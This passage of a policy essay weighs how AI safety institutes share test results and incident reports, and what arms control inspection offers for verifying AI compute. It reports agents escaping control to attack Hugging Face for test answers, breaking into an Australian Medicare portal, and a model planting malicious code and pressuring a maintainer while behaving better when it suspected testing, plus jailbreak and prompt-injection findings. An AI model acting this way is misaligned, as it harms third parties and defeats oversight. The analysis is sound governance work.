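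The network's membership had not changed when UK AISI (2026) described that year's work. In July, the network issued its main product of the year, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to the automated testing of language models. CAISI had hosted the San Diego meeting, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that the consensus reached there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

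The American administration disliked much of what the old institute stood for, but it stayed in the network and helped write the guide. This fits the expectation that developing shared test methods is the easiest task for a network. The guide does not require anyone to tell other members that a domestic model has failed a test.

### Which agencies can compel disclosure

An agency can report only what it knows, and the institutes know mainly what developers choose to show them. According to CSIS, the American institute's director said in 2024 that all the leading developers had committed to working with the institute on testing. Those commitments were voluntary, and CAISI still relies on voluntary agreements.

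| Authority | In the institute network? | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Yes | None |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Yes | None |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Can demand documents, test models and seek fines |
| US Federal Trade Commission | No | Can subpoena documents and testimony in consumer-protection cases |
| California attorney general | No | Can subpoena documents in investigations under state law |
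| Cyberspace Administration of China | No | Can require security assessments and details of training data for public services |

The institutes in Washington and London are closest to the leading developers but cannot compel them, and the American authorities that can are outside the network. The EU is the exception, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2026, cover American companies that sell in Europe. In that respect the AI Office is more like the PCAOB than a home agency.

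CAISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer invites it to, though it can test publicly downloadable models without asking. CSIS hoped that the institutes might come to resemble the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose crash ratings made safety a selling point for cars. That agency, however, can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the manufacturer, and it can order a recall.

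### Why an agency might shield a developer

This dependence gives an institute a reason to be discreet. Adan and colleagues point out that companies may be less willing to sign testing agreements if they know the results will be shared. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a letter asking Congress to make the American institute permanent by law. The institute thus needed the companies' goodwill to survive as well as to get access to their models.

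The earlier condition for reporting, B + qS > C, can take this into account. Let V be the value to the agency of continued access to the company's models, and a the chance that reporting would end it. The agency now reports only if

B + qS > C + aV.

With B = 3, S = 20 and C = 10, as before, the agency reported if the chance of exposure, q, was above 0.35. If V is 10 and a is 0.4, the right-hand side rises from 10 to 14, which raises the threshold to 0.55. If an agency can compel access, a is close to zero. A legal power to demand information therefore makes an agency better informed and also removes one of its reasons for keeping quiet.

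Officials could also become lenient because staff move between the institutes and the leading companies. Few people outside those companies know how to test the most advanced models, so the institutes hire from them and lose staff to them. The American institute's first head of safety, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Among American bank examiners, though, loyalty to the local economy seems to have been a bigger cause of leniency than hopes of a job in the industry.

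Governments have tied their prestige, and increasingly their armed forces, to their national AI developers. A fault in a model that soldiers or spies use is a secret, because an enemy could exploit it. Adan and colleagues also expected institutes to withhold a model's design and the techniques for drawing out its abilities, since rivals could use both to build stronger systems.

The law often discourages such reporting too. In the United States, it is a crime for an official to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority or to leak classified test results. China's 2021 rules on software flaws require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and forbid anyone to pass unpublished flaws to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese official or engineer would therefore need permission from a higher authority to warn an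 American counterpart that an AI agent had found such a flaw.

### What CAISI has published on Chinese and American models

CAISI's publications offer a limited test of whether a home agency treats domestic developers more gently. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. When testers used a common technique to get round safeguards, the same model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's line. Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, presented the results as proof of American dominance. CAISI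 later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also trailed the leading American models.

The treatment of American models has varied. In November 2024, before it was renamed, the American institute published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart. They reported that the safeguards they tested could be bypassed in most cases, an unflattering finding about an American product, although they added that other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses. The following month they published results for OpenAI's o1.

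In September 2025 CAISI disclosed two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Together they could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, before the public learned of them. Disclosing flaws only after they are fixed is normal practice in computer security, because early publication would help attackers. It also let CAISI present the episode as a success for cooperation between government and industry.

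The contrast suggests a national bias in what CAISI emphasises, but it is weaker evidence that CAISI conceals anything. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so CAISI owed the company no confidentiality and other researchers could check the figures. The American models in the DeepSeek report were benchmarks for the Chinese ones, and the report does not show what CAISI may have found in private tests of unreleased American models. A fairer test would be whether CAISI publishes a serious American failure that the developer has not fixed and would prefer to hide.

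Chinese officials will read the DeepSeek report as the work of a competitor. In a network, they would probably discount CAISI's reassurances about American models, just as Americans would discount a Chinese agency's.

### Accidents, courts and quarrels at home

Governments also have reasons to expose their own developers. An AI agent that escapes from a test can reach computers at home as easily as abroad. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with American government websites, including two run by the SEC, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). They read only public information there. The agents did more harm to Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. In July, about 700 of them attacked it for two and a half days, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity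 test.

The attack led California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI and sue it on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of them at most.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered California's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that every major developer faces the same problem (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court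 has yet decided who is right. But if a state with subpoena powers struggles to get the details from a company on its own territory, an institute that depends on the company's goodwill may know much less.

The lawsuit also made the figure of 80 public. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported it the next day in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Beijing could therefore learn about OpenAI's lapses without CAISI's help.

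Hostility to OpenAI crosses party lines. California's government is run by Democrats, while Florida's attorney general, who sued the company in June, is a Republican. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. Information about developers can also come out through legislatures. According to Johnson, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing.

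Federal agencies have also moved against American developers. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection inquiry. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). This is good evidence that the US government does not protect its leading developers from all scrutiny. The inquiry is less helpful to foreign governments, since the commission generally has to keep subpoenaed material confidential unless it goes to court.

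The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic is a more awkward example. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Another federal court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

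The American government was willing to hurt Anthropic, one of the country's best AI developers, because the company limited military use of Claude. It did not complain that Claude was unsafe. A government that wants unrestricted military use of a model has more reason to keep the model's faults secret from rivals, even while it is fighting the developer in court.

### The Medicare breach

Australia learned about an accident on its own territory from OpenAI, the company responsible. In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent without the usual safeguards research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

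Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath of the breach, using nearly a hundred pages of messages that the Australian government released to parliament. News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, counted in Canberra time.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Probably nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
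| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI, then staff at Services Australia and the cyber-intelligence agency |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs, and it had recorded the breach by 12 August. Two weeks later the company published a report on the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, only on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the message about 36 hours later. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, on 15 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the *Guardian*. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email.

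Evidence of the breach apparently went unread in OpenAI's records for the first 54 days. OpenAI could have told Australia during the next 29 days but did not. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, that September, but Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach.

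No evidence has emerged that CAISI or any other American agency knew before Australia did, so from what is public, the company appears to have delayed, rather than an agency shielding it. Australia could not have told the difference at the time, but the two problems need different remedies. A legal deadline with penalties could have shortened OpenAI's 29-day delay, but it would not help if a home agency received the news on time and kept it from its peers.

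The case still shows a weakness in relying on home agencies. American officials had good reason to ask OpenAI which other systems its agents had reached, at least after its August report on Hugging Face. If they didn't ask, or got no answer, they were as uninformed as BaFin was about Wirecard. Australia and the United States both belonged to the institute network, but the warning went to a public inbox.

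Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. The chance of exposure looked low, and the company reported anyway, which counts against the most pessimistic view of developers. But OpenAI found the breach only because it was investigating an attack that had already come to light, and by then it had reason to expect more scrutiny. It has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

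An agency could hardly have run this search itself. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models examine about 50 petabytes of records on some 7,000 specialised chips. At that rate, it would spend the FSB's annual budget in little more than a month. Even a well-funded regulator will need the developer to look for its own accidents, and can at best check whether the developer's search was adequate.

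Australia's reaction to the OpenAI breach shows how a government balances safety against investment. The governing Labor party wants American AI companies to invest in the country, as Pearlman (2026) notes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, but it still set up a task force, considered whether OpenAI had broken the law and began to consider mandatory reporting. The released messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. If a government that had done nothing wrong wanted to control when the public heard, one whose own developer was at fault would want that control even more.

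Anthropic told the inquiry that it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". The claim suited Anthropic as a competitor, and no similar breach in Australia has tested it.

### Warnings that went to allies

Two other episodes involved agencies directly. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding the methods, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). Three days earlier the National Security Agency, which protects American secrets and intercepts foreign ones, had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to newer standards. The United States also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed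 that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The American government shared important news about its own developers' models with Britain, one of its closest intelligence partners. Britain could help to check the finding and was unlikely to use it against American networks. Nothing made public suggests that Washington gave Beijing the same briefing. A detailed warning would help China to protect its banks, but it could also help Chinese spies to read American messages and deprive American spies of a way to read Chinese ones. The United States has an established procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and disclosure is much easier to choose when the recipient is an ally.

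The companies did tell the whole world that a danger existed. A network of rivals may be able to expect about that much in such a case. The warning is still of some use, because any government can start replacing old cryptography without knowing exactly what is wrong with it.

Britain's AI Security Institute has disclosed more publicly, though about a foreign developer's model. During a test the institute ran in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute ran the test with internet access enabled and the model's cybersecurity safeguards disabled. It found that no harm resulted.

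In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). It had replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, although when asked separately the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they suspected a test. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

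The report is one of the best examples of candour by an agency in the network. The institute disclosed a mistake of its own as well as the model's behaviour, and risked its relations with a company whose cooperation is voluntary. But the developer was foreign, so national pride was not an obstacle, and Anthropic had also chosen to publish. The British institute's position was closer to that of the short sellers and journalists in the financial cases than to BaFin's, except that it had the developer's permission to look. A Chinese institute would struggle to get the same access to Claude, as would a British one to an unreleased Chinese model.

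### What reporting laws change

Other countries depend less on one agency's honesty when the law makes developers publish information or report to several authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

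New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will cut the normal deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is trivial for such companies, so embarrassment may deter them more. An Illinois law that takes effect on the same day is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Of these measures, only audits might reveal problems that a developer has not noticed or does not want to report.

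These laws tell foreign governments more about developers' safety plans than about incidents. Anyone can read a published safety framework and later ask whether the company followed it, although developers may redact parts of their public documents to protect trade secrets or national security. California keeps incident reports confidential, and from 2027 it will publish only an annual summary without the companies' names. A foreign government might learn that a model had deceived its developer, but not which model or how.

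California also defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach hurt nobody and, as far as is known, the agent did not deceive anyone at OpenAI, so the law probably did not require a report. A network that adopted California's definition would miss the kind of accident that most alarmed governments in 2026.

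The state laws also survive only if the federal government tolerates them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hold American companies back in the race with China. Competition with a rival can thus lead a government to attack sources of information that would make it harder to shield its own developers.

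China also has reporting duties, but the information goes to the state. A company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. These deadlines are stricter than California's, so Chinese regulators may well learn of some accidents sooner than American ones. Foreign governments gain little from this unless Beijing shares the information.

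China's planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). It is not yet clear whether the new rules will require developers to publish anything. China has no elected official who, like Bonta, can sue a leading developer against the central government's wishes, and its newspapers and courts answer to the Party.

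Outsiders can make up for part of this by testing the models themselves. Many of the best Chinese models can be downloaded, so CAISI didn't need permission to test attacks on DeepSeek's. DeepSeek also published some safety results in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. But outsiders can't learn from a downloaded model about accidents during its training, or about a stronger model that the company hasn't released. Foreign governments have several possible sources for such information about an American developer, including state prosecutors, former employees and Congress. They have far fewer for a Chinese developer, and would depend much more on what Chinese officials chose to tell them.

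## What arms control inspection adds and what it costs

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union did not expect each other's officials to volunteer bad news, so they sent inspectors under some of their treaties. Governments have often refused such inspections because they bring a rival's agents close to military secrets.

### How inspectors checked a promise about warheads

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads sit on each missile.

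Verification under New START began with a declaration, a state's own formal statement of what it holds. Each side told the other how many warheads it had put on each missile, and gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier. The treaty also gave each side the right to make 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2024). Ten were to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites that held only non-deployed ones.

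At a missile or submarine base, New START inspectors chose a missile, counted its warheads and compared the number with the declaration. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the numbers did not match, the inspectors' government could demand an explanation in a joint commission and, if still dissatisfied, leave the treaty at three months' notice. An American negotiator, Edward Warner, told the Senate that each side would know the other could uncover "discrepancies between what is reported and what is actually happening", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

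Much of the deterrent comes from letting the inspectors choose which missile to check. Suppose a tenth of a country's missiles carry more warheads than it declared. The country would never choose to show one of these, but inspectors who pick one missile at random on each visit have a 10 per cent chance of finding one in a single visit and a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one in ten visits.

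| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Chance that one visit finds one | Chance that ten visits find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% |

Inspectors would probably miss small-scale cheating, but the cheating country would also gain little from it. About half of America's 400 land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Secretly putting three warheads on eight of those missiles would add 16 warheads, or about 1 per cent of the treaty limit.

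Random checks would be less reassuring for limits on AI training, where inspectors would need to be confident of catching the first secret run.

### The monitors at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Compliance was harder to verify at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, where the factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 went on assembling the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. One of the main differences was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

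Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's country for as long as 13 years. In July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, where a company had made rocket motors for a banned American missile. They could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans weighed and measured any wagon large enough to hold a banned missile, and used an imaging machine to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and look inside.

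The American monitors at Votkinsk could tell whether an SS-20 was leaving the factory without learning how the factory built the SS-25. They could not tell whether the Soviet Union was making banned missiles elsewhere, so the United States still relied on satellites and inspections at other declared sites.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia, based on intelligence, of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

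### How New START ended

New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, The Republic reported. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine before Russia returned. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in response.

The American government could still watch Russia's forces from outside. It concluded that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but its 2024 report said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during part of that year. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this judgement relied on satellites and other intelligence. Without inspectors and declarations, the Americans could not check individual missiles against a list, so they could not be sure whether Russia had exceeded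 the limit.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries' strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year, without verification, but President Trump did not accept. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". As of December, negotiations on new limits had not begun, according to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

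Disputes unrelated to AI could disrupt an AI inspection treaty. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Data centre inspections could end because of a similar dispute, even if no one had broken a rule about AI.

### How inspectorates depend on declarations

Arms control inspectors depend on the state they inspect more than a comparison with peer networks suggests. The IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material, known as safeguards, start from accounts that each country's national authority keeps. Inspectors examine those accounts, measure samples and install seals and cameras.

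In the central calculation, inspectors take the material a plant held at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find. A plant that began with 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, received 200 and shipped 150 should have 1,050. If inspectors measure only 1,046 kilograms, then 4 are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so a 4-kilogram shortfall is worrying, although in a plant this size it could also be measurement error.

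This method works only for material the agency knows about. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and reported no problems. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites. Inspectors uncovered most of the programme only after Iraq lost the war and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

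The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with an additional protocol. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities and allow inspectors into a wider range of places. Inspectors can also take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. The agency now makes more use of satellite images and intelligence from other governments. An AI inspectorate that visited only the data centres on a government's list would repeat the weakness of the earlier system. It would raise the chance of exposure for problems at declared sites but barely change it for problems elsewhere.

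Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in the other's territory, declared or not. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), trains staff for these inspections. But no member had requested one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no request has come to light since.

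Governments have several reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. The accused state may retaliate with a challenge of its own, the accusing state may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and inspectors who find nothing may seem to clear a guilty state. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have instead asked it for more limited missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. As of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had also not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use.

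The United States says that the Sudanese army used chemical weapons in 2024. Sudan set up a national committee to investigate, which reported in July 2026 that it had found no evidence. The American ambassador replied that "domestic bureaucratic mechanisms are not a substitute for treaty compliance and independent verification" and asked Sudan to give the OPCW full access. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Sudan said it had invited American experts and received no answer. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that Sudan also has a seat until May 2027 on the council considering the allegations. The national committee is an extreme example of a home agency judging its own side, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest remedy has so far made no difference.

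Inspectors also need money from the states they inspect. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The organisation warned that it might have to pause work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a country can hide violations when a treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's main sponsors, but after it came into force in 1975 the Soviets expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the West learned the scale of the programme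 only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

The Sverdlovsk leak also suggests that states may not send honest alerts about some AI incidents. The leak was killing Soviet citizens, and foreign doctors might have helped. But an honest report would have exposed an illegal programme, so the Soviet government lied for 13 years. A state that has an AI accident inside a secret military project would face a similar choice between getting help and keeping the project secret.

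Governments negotiated an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the visits would endanger the secrets of its biodefence programme and drug companies without catching cheats.

### The transparency-security trade-off

That argument is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, which Coe and Vaynman (2019) use in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* to explain why countries so rarely limit their weapons. They argue that fear of cheating alone can't explain this, because a country could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect anywhere it wanted.

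In the model, country B may arm in secret, and country A watches for signs of it. A can respond to arming with war, sanctions or an arms race, all of which are costly. The two can instead agree that B will not arm and that A will offer B better terms in their dispute. B then decides whether to allow monitoring.

In each period, a secret effort costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. Let G be B's gain from succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and let S be the total benefit to both countries of having a deal. If the effort has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. With d as the discount factor again, B can be trusted to comply if

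d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most A can offer B for complying, multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered. λ appears on the left because B's success would also reveal the cheating.

With illustrative values of d = 0.9, λ = 0.1, G = 8, S = 1 and k = 0.1, the temptation is 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62 and the left-hand side is 0.09 + 0.81τ. The chance of detection, τ, must therefore be at least 0.65. This minimum is the transparency requirement, and it would rise to 0.83 if a secret effort were slightly more likely to succeed (λ = 0.12).

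Inspection must also leave B secure. Inspectors may learn where B is weak, which would make an attack or an arms race more attractive to A. Beyond some level of access, A would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal, so B will not allow that much. Suppose A needs a 0.65 chance of detection, but B can safely allow only enough access for a 0.5 chance. No deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one. If negotiators find a less revealing way to inspect, and the safe maximum rises to 0.8, any chance of detection between 0.65 and 0.8 will work.

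Coe and Vaynman test this on three sets of cases. After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces and question the office that had hidden the weapons programmes, which also organised his protection. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits that most threatened the regime, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq had no such weapons by the time the United States invaded in 2003.

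Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory could switch from making airliners to making bombers, so a limit would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were.

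The United States and the Soviet Union made most of their Cold War arms agreements about weapons that each could count without inspecting the other's sites. A proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, but after spy satellites had improved, a similar negotiation led to the SALT I agreements of 1972. The INF Treaty is the main case in which the two countries found a less intrusive way to inspect sites. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. As a compromise, each country stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah.

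The theory fits these cases well, but Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials said at the time, and officials can use secrecy as an excuse. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their own generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. China's refusal to open audit files may likewise have protected both state secrets and bad accounts.

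Other scholars emphasize domestic politics, since hawks in both countries often opposed arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block treaties because the trade-off prevents monitoring that would satisfy them. That may be true of hawks who fear cheating, but others simply want to win the race.

### Finding the data centres

For AI, the theory suggests starting with whatever a rival can observe without being given access. Wagman prefers the financial model partly because AI has no counterpart to the identifiable state facilities of nuclear weapons programmes. Private companies own most AI infrastructure, but this is less of an obstacle to inspection than it may seem, because the OPCW has long inspected private chemical plants, including American ones.

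The largest AI data centres are hard to hide because they need huge buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, all of which satellites can photograph. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that by 2030 the biggest training run might need 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people uses.

According to Belfield, many steps in the production of advanced chips involve only one to three firms worldwide, whereas each item on the main list of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A register could give every advanced chip an identity number and record who bought it. Inspectors could then pick a data centre, count a sample of its chips and compare them with the register, much as New START's inspectors compared warheads with a list.

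Counting chips does not show what they are used for, because the same data centre can be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. In this respect, data centres are more like the aircraft factories of the 1930s than the shipyards. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is hardest when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is deeply embedded in both. AI meets both conditions. In such cases, inspectors need to see more to detect a violation, and what they see is more likely to include other secrets.

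### Accounting for large training runs

Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by keeping accounts of computing power, much as the IAEA does for plutonium. Suppose an agreement requires governments to declare any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that several governments have considered or adopted. An H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 2.9 million chip-days, or a little over three months on 30,000 H100s, and less time on the same number of newer chips.

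Over 90 days, a data centre with 30,000 such chips has 2.7 million chip-days. If inspectors can account for 2.1 million as customer services, maintenance and declared research, 600,000 are unexplained. That is enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so this data centre could not have carried out a forbidden run on its own. The inspectors would still need to add up the unexplained use at other sites.

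Better algorithms weaken this kind of accounting. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need 10²⁵ two years later, and the unexplained computing power in the example would be enough to train it twice. Negotiators could lower the threshold, but inspectors would then have to check many more data centres and could accept only much smaller gaps in the accounts. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers could spread training over many sites.

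It would also be hard to confirm the 2.1 million chip-days without reading the customers' data. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The inspector learns whether the chip is available but not what it is computing, much as the Americans at Votkinsk learned the size of a missile but not its design.

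Technical studies since then have been cautiously optimistic. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. If one layer fails, another may still detect a violation. But Baker and colleagues caution that developers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, concludes that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances if they invested heavily in the equipment. Both studies suggest that rivals who signed an agreement now would have to wait for good monitoring.

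Delays in improving monitoring matter more for AI than they did for missiles. If the need for monitoring rises during a pause, as in Gan's model, rivals who start with weak monitoring and hope to improve it later could fall further behind what is needed.

### What inspectors would miss, and what they might learn

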